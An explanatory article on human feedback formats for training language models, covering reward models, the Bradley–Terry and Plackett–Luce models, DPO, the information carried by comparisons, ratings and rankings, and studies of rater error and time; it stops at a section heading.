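# Human feedback for training AI: what each format costs, what it tells the model, and how raters' errors shape the result

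## What is human feedback, and how does it train a model?

Human feedback means people's judgements of a model's output, which developers use to change how the model behaves. The people who judge are called raters, and they may be paid by a company or be ordinary users of a product. Their judgements matter most where there is no formula for measuring success. A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but nobody has written a formula that scores how helpful an explanation is or how tactful a letter is, although most people can recognise these qualities when they read the text.

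Human feedback comes late in the training of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which gives it knowledge but no guidance on how to use it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it half the time. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three processes. Raters evaluate samples of the model's output. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those evaluations. Training then adjusts the original model to produce answers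 that the reward model scores highly.

### One prompt in five formats

Suppose a user asks why the Earth has seasons. Answer A explains in one sentence that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for part of the year. Answer B gives the same explanation at greater length and in better prose, but adds the false claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, when it is farthest away. A careful rater would record different information about these answers depending on the feedback format.

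| Format | The rater's task | What the rater might record |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judgement | Give a single answer one of two verdicts | A: thumbs up. B: thumbs down. |
| Comparison | Choose the better of two answers | A is better than B. |
| Ranking | Put three or more answers in order | A, then B, then a third answer that blames the seasons on distance alone. |
| Rating | Score a single answer on a scale of more than two points | A: 6 out of 7. B: 3 out of 7. |
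| Written feedback | Say what is wrong or how to improve the answer | "B explains the tilt well, but the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. Cut the last sentence." |

Each record leaves something out. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the less bad one, and that a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Two thumbs up show that both answers are acceptable, but not which is better. Ratings show which is better and roughly by how much, but only if raters use the scale in the same way. They often don't, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback formats. Only the written comment shows where B went wrong, and someone then has to turn it into something a training algorithm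 can use. The formats also differ in how many bits of information one judgement can carry.

Developers often collect feedback in several formats but train on only one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this type. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. Raters also gave each answer an overall rating from 1 to 7 and made eleven yes/no judgements about it, such as whether it made up facts, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. In its early work, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one of two answers. Lambert notes that the reward model's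 training data recorded only which answer the rater preferred.

Researchers use the phrase "binary feedback" for both comparisons and yes/no judgements. Casper and colleagues use "binary preference feedback" to mean a comparison. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* uses "binary preference" in the same way, but uses "binary desirable/undesirable feedback" for yes/no judgements, the data for a training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists "binary trajectory comparisons" and "binary critique" in separate rows of one table. A claim that binary feedback is enough for some purpose could therefore refer to either format, and readers can tell which by checking how many answers the rater saw at a time.

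### From judgements to a reward model

Having raters score every answer the model tries during training would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) observed that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch and judge. They instead collected a modest number of judgements, fit a reward model to them, and used that model for the rest of the scoring.

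For language, the reward model is usually itself a language model with a changed final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward. Raters who make comparisons never supply such a number. Developers therefore need an assumption that connects rewards to choices, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

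Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. If A's reward is higher by 1.1, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and the chance is 1/1.33, or about 75%. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change its predictions.

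Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.1 in A's favour, a rater who chooses A adds 0.29 to the total penalty, and a rater who chooses B adds 1.39. If three in four raters choose A, the total is smallest when the gap is about 1.1.

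The fitted gap measures how consistently raters choose A, which can differ a good deal from how much better A is. Much of what can go wrong with human feedback follows from this. For example, a trivial improvement that every rater notices produces a large gap, while a serious error that half the raters miss can produce none.

### Training against the reward model

The developer then lets the language model answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage without any human labels. They did not let the model chase the reward freely, however. From each answer's reward they subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

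reward − β × log(probability of the answer now / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model has become twenty times as likely to give some answer as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so a model whose answers become very different may get high rewards for poor ones. Without the penalty, the model may also end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

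The choice of β largely determines the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues use the known result that the best possible solution under this penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For the earlier reward gap of 1.1, the odds of A against B rise threefold when β is 1 and about 60,000-fold when β is 0.1. Spread over an answer of a hundred words, the larger increase takes a rise of only about 12% in the probability of each word. Actual training only approaches this optimum, but it can still turn a preference that one rater in four did not share into something close to a rule for the model.

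Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new judgements of the improved model's answers and fitting a new reward model to those judgements. Lambert considers the new judgements important because models differ in how they write, and a reward model works best on text like the text it was trained on.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious and often unstable. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. They took the formula that gives the ideal model for a given reward and solved it for the reward. The reward equals β times the logarithm of (the response's probability under the ideal model / its probability under the starting model), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a lot of computation to calculate,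 but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt.

The resulting prediction of the rater's choice depends only on the probabilities the two models give to the two answers, so the developer can fit it to the comparisons directly. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their experiments on models of up to six billion parameters (the models' adjustable numbers), DPO matched or beat the older procedure on summaries and short dialogues.

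DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the same assumptions. It still needs comparisons and, in its original form, relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Its formula also keeps the penalty for drift, because every probability appears relative to the starting model's. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also makes this point. A separate reward model does have some advantages. Developers can test it on its own, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, and can use it to score answers that no rater has seen, whereas basic DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

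### Random error and shared bias

Both methods treat the raters' choices as evidence of quality, but raters make mistakes. How much those mistakes harm training depends on whether they are random or systematic.

Some errors are random. One rater means to choose A but clicks B, and on the next item another rater makes the opposite mistake. Over a thousand judgements, these mistakes largely cancel out, and A still comes out ahead.

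Most raters share a bias toward B because they mistake its length and polish for knowledge and overlook the false sentence about July. Collecting a thousand more judgements would only reinforce the reward model's higher score for B.

Christiano and colleagues designed their reward model to allow for random rater error. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the predicted chance of a correct choice never rises above 95%. This limit keeps a single mistake on an easy pair from changing the reward model drastically.

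Shared bias can't be allowed for so simply, because the choices alone don't show that it is an error. Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across raters. In one of their examples, raters who had to pick text that satisfied certain constraints could end up favouring evasive answers with little substance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists biases towards long answers and towards fluent but wrong ones among the common faults of preference data. Even small biases can matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper on how raters' condition while working affects their choices, gives a hypothetical example in which a bias raises the chance of preferring one answer from 50% to 53%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.1, the ideal solution would more than triple the odds of the favoured answer.

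Raters can disagree without either of them making a mistake. One user may want detail that another finds tedious, and the Bradley–Terry fit treats this difference in taste the same way as an accidental click. Two InstructGPT raters judging the same item agreed about 73% of the time, but their disagreements in the other 27% of cases were not necessarily mistakes.

### How the method arose, and its place in 2026

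Training on human feedback is older than chatbots. The history given by Kaufmann and colleagues includes TAMER, a 2009 method that learned from rewards a person gave directly, and two groups that independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011. These early systems worked on small problems. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used preferences to train deep neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each choice. Between half an hour and five hours of this work was enough for most tasks. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

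Researchers then applied the method to text, at first mainly to summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train InstructGPT to handle the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a first round of training and then ranked the model's own answers. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

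In 2026, developers train models on other signals as well as human judgements. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer. For open-ended tasks, developers also use AI feedback, in which a model judges in place of a rater, usually at a far lower price. The judging model often works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. It checks each criterion and combines the results into a reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Rubrics and comparisons are the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study comparing the two.

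The large developers still pay for human judgement. Anthropic pays raters for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of Gemini's training. According to *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, Google Cloud customers can also tune Gemini models on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But in the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert says AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation. He adds that, apart from comparisons, developers now buy human work mainly for writing prompts and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. The exact mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is not public.

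## How much can one judgement tell the learner?

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a tossed coin landed heads or tails. A record with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

The number of possible responses limits how much information one judgement can carry. A yes/no judgement or a comparison of two answers has two possible outcomes, so it can carry at most one bit. A rating from 1 to 7 can carry up to 2.81 bits. K answers can be ranked in K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 orders, so a ranking can carry up to log₂(K!) bits, which is 2.58 for three answers, 4.58 for four and 18.5 for nine. Written feedback has no practical limit, although a learner may extract only a little of what a comment contains. These limits don't account for time, and ranking nine answers takes much longer than comparing two.

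### Errors and lopsided verdicts

A judgement reaches its ceiling only if the rater makes no mistakes and every outcome is equally likely beforehand. Suppose the learner starts with no idea which of two answers is better, and the rater picks the better one with probability p. The comparison then conveys this many bits:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

One judgement from a rater who is right 75% of the time conveys 0.19 bits. A rater who is right 90% of the time conveys 0.53 bits, almost three times as much, and one who is right half the time conveys nothing. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time together convey 0.33 bits about a pair, a little less than twice 0.19, because the learner gains no information about the pair when they disagree.

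The p in this formula is the rater's accuracy on the question the developer cares about. A rater who always prefers the longer answer provides a full bit of information about which answer is longer, but none about which is correct if length is unrelated to correctness.

Verdicts that nearly always come out the same way carry little information, even when raters make no mistakes. If users give a thumbs up to 95% of answers, a thumbs down carries log₂(1/0.05) = 4.3 bits, but a thumbs up carries only 0.07, so the average is 0.29 bits per verdict. Comparisons also carry little information when the learner can already predict the winner, for example because one answer comes from a much stronger model.

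### Why close comparisons matter most

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model has to learn the size of the reward gap as well as its direction. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. For one comparison, the Fisher information about the gap is p(1 − p), where p here is the chance that a rater prefers A. After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap (its typical distance from the truth) is about 1/√(n × p(1 − p)).

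| Chance that a rater prefers A | Reward gap | Fisher information per comparison | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 0.19 | 133 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.01 | about 2,500 |

When raters almost always choose A, a quality gap of 4.6 is hard to tell from a gap of 6, even with a hundred choices. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that the worst-case error is unbounded if there is no limit on how much items can differ in quality. They attributed this to the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities.

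Close comparisons measure the size of a gap between two answers well, but it takes many of them to show which answer is better. If the gap is 0.1, raters choose the better answer 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons before the estimated gap is likely to be two standard errors from zero. With a gap of 1.1, about 18 are enough. A single close comparison still helps because a reward model pools thousands of them from different prompts.

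Two answers can also be close in quality because they are nearly the same text, and comparing them then teaches the model little. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses reward models that score an answer by weighting a fixed list of its features. In its formulas, a comparison adds p(1 − p) multiplied by the squared difference between the two answers' features, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Near-copies split raters evenly, but their features barely differ, so the product is close to zero. The most useful pairs are therefore similar in quality but have different features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a developer who can choose the pairs should pick those whose differences the existing data cover worst.

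Close comparisons are also the ones raters find hardest. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chipmaker NVIDIA collected comparisons of more than 40,000 pairs of answers and told raters to lean towards the shorter answer when they considered two tied. The comparisons that are most informative under Bradley–Terry may therefore partly reflect this rule about length. Wang and colleagues left pairs out of reward-model training when the raters' verdicts averaged out to a tie.

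Very easy comparisons also lose the largest share of their information when raters sometimes answer at random. If a rater does so 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the Fisher information falls by 19% for an evenly matched pair, but by 86% for a pair on which an attentive rater would choose A 99% of the time.

### Is a score worth more than a comparison?

A rating can carry more information than a comparison, but Shah and colleagues found that its advantage is smaller than this suggests. They modelled a score as an item's true quality plus random noise, and a comparison as a record of which of two items came out ahead after noise was added to the difference in their quality. A score in this model can be any real number, while a comparison carries at most one bit. Even so, the error in the estimated qualities depends on the number of judgements and the number of items in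 the same way for both formats, apart from a constant factor. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, regardless of the size of the dataset.

Much of the extra detail in a noisy score is noise. Suppose a rater could report the noisy difference between two items as an exact number, and the developer kept only its sign. If the items are evenly matched and the noise follows a bell curve, the sign retains 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information about the true difference. If the items differ by twice the standard deviation of the noise, the sign retains only 13%, so a score adds the most when the difference is large.

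Some published estimates favour scores much more. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) calculate that replacing comparisons of K answers with graded scores reduces the number of judgements needed by a factor of the order of K log K, or about 24 for eight answers. The calculation assumes that the learner observes each answer's exact score, and in their experiments a language model supplied the scores. If judgements were free of error, comparisons would do well too, since comparing all 28 pairs of eight answers would settle their order, against eight scores. Because human ratings are noisy, Shah and colleagues' model is a better guide to them.

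### What a ranking adds

The usual model for rankings, named Plackett–Luce after the statistician and the psychologist who developed it, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Write w(A) for exp(r(A)), where r(A) is the reward of answer A. The chance that a rater puts four answers in the order A, B, C, D is then:

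w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(B) / (w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) × w(C) / (w(C) + w(D))

With only two answers, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. If four answers have rewards of 3.3, 2.2, 1.1 and 0, the three factors are about 0.68, 0.69 and 0.75, so a rater has a 35% chance of getting the whole order right. A rater comparing only two neighbouring answers would order them correctly 75% of the time.

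For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to those instead of using this formula. The six pairs from a ranking of four are not independent, because if the rater put A above B and B above C, then A must be above C. Six independent comparisons could come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 correspond to an order. The other 40 contain a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A single mistake can also affect several pairs, since a rater who misreads the worst answer and puts it first gets all three pairs containing that answer wrong.

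Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true rewards if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. The estimate from the full formula varies less from one large dataset to another, so splitting wastes some information. Their variance formulas imply that, when the answers are equally good, a ranking of four carries about as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons, of which splitting recovers 3.6. A ranking of nine carries about as much as 12.3, of which splitting recovers 10.8. Splitting is therefore a reasonable shortcut, but a developer who counts the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as 36 independent comparisons overstates the evidence about threefold.

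The theorem on variance applies to large datasets. For limited data, Zhu and colleagues' guarantee is worse for the full formula by a factor that grows with K, though they suspect the cause is a loose proof rather than a weak method.

### What cancels when both answers share a prompt

Ratings also depend on the prompt. Suppose a rater scores two answers to a hard legal question 3 and 2 out of 7, and two answers to a request for a pancake recipe 6 and 5. The three-point difference between the prompts may mean only that the legal question was hard to answer well, or that the rater dislikes reading about law. A learner that fits the scores directly has to fit this difference too, and may do so by rewarding the style of recipes. Fitting the differences between answers to the same prompt removes the three-point difference and leaves only the one-point gaps.

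Let the score of answer a to prompt x be f(x, a) + b(x), where b(x) depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels b(x) and leaves f(x, a) − f(x, a′). The same cancellation lets DPO ignore the term that takes a lot of computation. A preference for long answers remains, because length differs between the two answers. Subtracting discards any useful information in b(x), such as whether the answers to that prompt were good at all.

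In *Pointwise or Pairwise* (September 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues worked out when this cancellation is worthwhile. They gave two learners the same numerical scores. The pointwise learner fitted the scores themselves, and the pairwise learner fitted the differences between scores for the same prompt. This separates the effect of subtraction from how well people give each kind of judgement.

When the learner chooses among a finite number of candidate reward functions, the pointwise method's error bound includes a term for the prompt effects that the candidates can't represent. This term doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and the pairwise bound doesn't include it. Lee and colleagues also constructed an example in which the pointwise method fails, while the pairwise method becomes almost certain to find the best answers as the number of prompts grows.

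The result changes for linear reward functions, which add up weighted features of the answer. Subtraction still removes the prompt effects, but it can make the estimate noisier. If most of the answers to each prompt are alike in the feature that matters, few pairs of answers differ in it, and the pairwise learner gets little information. The pointwise learner can still compare scores across prompts. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight answers to each, the pointwise method did better when there were no prompt effects. When informative pairs were rare, the pairwise method did better only when the prompt effects were large.

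Lee and colleagues then tried both methods on text. They collected 1,000 prompts, generated 1,000 answers to each with a small Llama model, and scored the answers with each of three existing reward models. Each learner trained on 800 of the prompts, then picked answers to the other 200. With at least 64 scored answers per training prompt, the pairwise method clearly came closer to the best available answer. With 512, its shortfall was 9.7% to 24% smaller than the other method's, depending on the reward model. Human raters rarely judge that many answers per prompt. InstructGPT's, for example, ranked at most nine. The proofs also concern numerical scores and squared errors, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for Bradley–Terry.

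### Cases where one format carries nothing

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, October 2026) gives examples in which one of two formats, yes/no judgements or comparisons, is useless while the other works. The learner tries to find an unknown number that determines both which samples appear and how good each one is. A yes/no judgement records whether a sample's quality exceeds a fixed bar, and a comparison records which of two samples is better. Neither contains any errors.

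In one example, the samples lie between −1 and 1 on a line, and a sample is better the closer it lies to an unknown centre. The bar for a yes is so low that every sample passes, so the yes/no judgements give no information about the centre. This is an extreme version of the 95% thumbs-up rate. A bar so high that no sample passes would be equally uninformative. A comparison, however, shows on which side of the midpoint between two samples the centre lies. With n comparisons, the learner can estimate the centre with an error that shrinks as 1/n, whereas the error from averaging n samples shrinks only as 1/√n. Jourdan and Flammarion also describe a less extreme case in which both verdicts occur but still carry no information.

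A learner can also get more from yes/no judgements than from comparisons. Suppose the samples follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are always more likely than large ones, and quality means likelihood. The smaller of two samples is then always better, whatever the unknown number is, so the learner gets no information about that number from a comparison. The cutoff between yes and no depends on the unknown number, so the learner can use yes/no judgements to locate it.

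These examples show that neither format always carries more information. They don't show how often real feedback resembles either extreme, and real raters make mistakes. Developers should check whether verdicts vary. If nearly every answer passes, they can set a stricter standard for passing or ask for comparisons. The choice of standard also affects methods that learn from yes/no judgements.

### An attempt to measure the formats on real data

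*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, the survey from August 2026, uses NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data to try to count the bits in real human judgements. Three to five raters judged each pair of answers. Each rater chose the better answer, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in one or two sentences.

The analysis separates each record into which answer the rater preferred, a score for how strongly they preferred it, and the written comment. A standard language tool turns each comment into a list of 384 numbers. A simple statistical classifier then predicts which answer most raters preferred, first from one rater's choice alone, then with that rater's score added, and then with the comment added too. The reduction in uncertainty at each step, measured in bits, shows how much information that part of the record adds.

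The direction of a rater's preference supplied most of the information about the majority preference, and scores and comments added only a little. Comments were more useful for predicting how strongly a rater preferred the chosen answer, adding 0.89 bits beyond what the direction revealed, out of a possible 1.58 bits for three levels of strength. This gain fell to about zero when the comments were shuffled among raters. The survey concludes that comparisons are often efficient for broad training and comments are more useful for targeted improvement.

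However, the test favours comparisons because each rater's choice helps decide the majority it is then used to predict. If three raters choose by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, since the other two both disagree with that rater only one time in four. By the formula above, each toss gives 0.19 bits of information about the majority, even though it gives none about the answers.

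NVIDIA's filtering strengthens the effect. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements on each pair that agreed most closely, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five raters tossed coins to decide which answer was slightly better, at least three would agree, so the filter would keep three identical verdicts. Any one of them would predict the majority perfectly. Real raters don't choose at random, but the number of bits still depends partly on how NVIDIA prepared the data.

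The comments predict the strength of a preference partly because they repeat it. NVIDIA's instructions required the first sentence of each comment to say that one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. In an example on NVIDIA's dataset page, a rater who gave the weakest score in favour of the first answer begins the comment by calling that answer "slightly better". It is unknown how much of the 0.89 bits comes from the explanation after that first sentence.

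The classifier may also underestimate how much information comments carry. A simple classifier can use all the information in a two-valued choice, but it can easily miss what a comment means once a general-purpose tool has compressed it into 384 numbers. The survey argues that using the same method for every part of the record keeps the comparison fair because any weakness affects all the estimates in the same direction, but this weakness would affect the estimate for comments more than the estimate for choices. The comments were also only 10 to 50 words long.

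A fairer test would use a target that none of the formats defines, such as whether code runs or a medical answer is correct, and would remove the opening sentence from each comment. According to the survey, a format's value depends on what it is used for. A comparison may give the learner nearly all the information about which of two proofs raters prefer without identifying the line that contains the mistake.

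## Should raters compare, rank or score?

The extra information in a score is an advantage only if people are about as good at scoring as at comparing. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each task had 100 participants, randomly assigned to score or compare. Those who scored gave a number for each item, such as the age of each of ten people in photographs. Those who compared saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the higher number, such as the older person.

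The researchers then turned the scores into comparisons. Guessing that one person was 40 and the next was 35 counted as choosing the first as older, and a tie counted as half an error. Five tasks had known answers. Advertising taglines and image search results had none, so for these two tasks "error" means how often participants disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
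|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Misspelled words in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

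Comparing produced fewer errors on every task. The advantage was smallest on the task most like judging a chatbot's answers, in which participants judged taglines on originality, clarity and relevance.

The times are for a whole task. Because the items came in pairs, people who compared probably gave about half as many answers as people who scored. If so, comparing took longer per answer than scoring for taglines (50 seconds against 34), slightly less time for ages (about 6 against 7), and much less for misspelled words (36 against 66) and city distances (about 10 against 19).

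### Why scores make poor comparisons

Asking raters which of two items is higher can give more accurate results than asking them to score each one, even though two scores also show which is higher. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare items by privately scoring each one and reporting the larger score. If they did, asking for the scores could not give worse results. Someone with no idea how many miles separate Boston from Chicago may still know that Los Angeles is farther from Boston. Asked for miles, that person makes two poor guesses, and the errors can reverse the order. Comparing helped much less when people judged how many words were misspelled, perhaps because they have to count them either way.

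A comparison gives less information than a score, so Shah and colleagues advise comparing only when the error per comparison is low enough, relative to the error in scores, to make up for this. They suggest first collecting a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers. Their theorem doesn't give developers a usable threshold, because its upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. A developer can instead estimate the items' true values from each set of judgements and see which estimates are closer to the known answers.

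The researchers did this for three tasks, repeatedly drawing five participants from each version. For city distances, comparisons roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168 on a scale where the true values run from −1 to 1. For piano notes, the gain was small compared with the variation between draws. For misspelled words, scores gave slightly less error, although individual comparisons had been wrong less often than individual scores. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. The case for comparing is therefore stronger when a developer needs to know which answer is better, rather than how much better.

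### How long each judgement takes

Three studies from 2026 timed both comparing and scoring, and reached different results. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) found that people took an average of 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to score one for both beauty and liking. A single score may have taken less time. The averages come from only five people, after the researchers excluded two who gave constant responses.

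Comparisons save less time if the model needs more of them than it would need scores. Bethi and colleagues calculate that five scores for each of 1,000 paintings would take 38 hours, while five comparisons per painting would take 15 hours and ten would take 30. In their experiments, a model trained on comparisons needed at least seven per painting to come within 5–10% of one trained on scores, and came that close only for paintings of recognisable scenes. They generated those comparisons from averages of five people's scores, so each contained less random error than a single rater's choice would.

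Comparing saved almost no time in Minni, Zhang and colleagues' *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026). Eight people took an average of 10.2 seconds to score how well a caption described an image, and 9.5 seconds to choose the better of two captions for the same image. Four of the eight were faster when comparing and four were slower. Without the slowest participant, the averages are 9.0 seconds for scoring and 9.1 for comparing. Minni and colleagues count the result as support for the claim that comparisons are faster, but it seems too weak for that. They attribute the small gap to raters having to read two captions instead of one when comparing.

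In the third study, comparing took far longer than scoring. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Scoring took about 7 hours in total, and comparing took about 108. Individual judgements took similar amounts of time, but there were many more pairs to compare than paintings to score. Each expert's median time was between 12 and 46 seconds for a painting and between 21 and 28 seconds for a pair. Each expert scored 50 paintings, which form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and compared 612 of those pairs.

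Comparing produced more consistent rankings than scoring, but took much longer. A ranking from one expert's comparisons had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. Going by the average times, one expert's comparisons took about seven hours, while three experts' scores took about an hour and a half in total. The second correlation is higher partly because three experts make up more of a panel of five than one does. Even so, scoring looks like the better use of expert time here. The experts could probably also have compared fewer pairs. When Zhao and colleagues tested smaller samples using an AI model's comparisons, the ranking stopped changing much well before 612 pairs.

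When raters compare many items, the choice of pairs also affects the error. In Shah and colleagues' analysis, the limit on the total error grows with the square of the number of items if the pairs are well spread, but with the cube if a single pair links two otherwise separate groups of items.

When developers train a chatbot, raters usually compare only answers to the same prompt. If there are two answers, raters make one comparison instead of giving two scores. The number of pairs per prompt grows only when the developer collects more answers to each prompt.

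### When reading takes most of the time

The answers that raters judge are usually much longer than a caption. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives the average length of the answers raters compared as 284 tokens, or word fragments. That is roughly 210 words. At 240 words a minute, reading two such answers takes about 105 seconds, not counting the prompt and any earlier conversation. Raters have to read both answers whether they score or compare them, so saving five seconds on the decision shortens the job by less than 5%.

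Very long texts can take too long for people to judge in any format. Llama 3's long-document training examples averaged 38,000 tokens, which would take about two hours to read at the same speed. Meta considered human annotation of such examples "largely impractical" and relied mainly on examples generated by earlier Llama models. It also found that using only comparisons of short texts in the later DPO stage did not harm the model's handling of long ones.

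When most of the cost is raters' reading time, a developer can get more feedback for the same money by asking for more than one judgment after each reading. Besides picking the better of two answers, a rater can say how much better it is or score both, and a rater who has read several answers can rank them.

### Rankings

Ranking provides more information per answer read than separate comparisons do. By the estimates given earlier for equally good answers, a ranking of nine provides about as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons. A rater reads nine answers to produce the ranking, whereas the separate comparisons would require about 25 readings. A ranking of four takes four readings, compared with about eight for the equivalent separate comparisons.

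These estimates assume that people rank as carefully as they compare, but ranking is harder. Putting four answers in order can take five head-to-head decisions, and ordering nine can take 19. A rater who has forgotten the third answer by the time the eighth comes up has to reread the third. A ranking also covers only one prompt, whereas a dozen separate comparisons could cover a dozen.

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt in two steps. They first scored each answer on its own, then put all the answers in order, as Ouyang and colleagues show in screenshots of the rating software. The scores should make ranking easier, because raters only have to look closely at answers with equal or similar scores. But a score based on a hasty first impression may also affect the ranking.

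Meta built some of its three-answer rankings for Llama 3 from a choice between two answers and an edit. After choosing the better answer, some raters improved it, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. Meta then ranked the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. Editing takes time, but the rater has already read the text. The ranking is correct only if the edit improved the answer, since no one separately compares the new version with the old one.

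### What "slightly better" is worth

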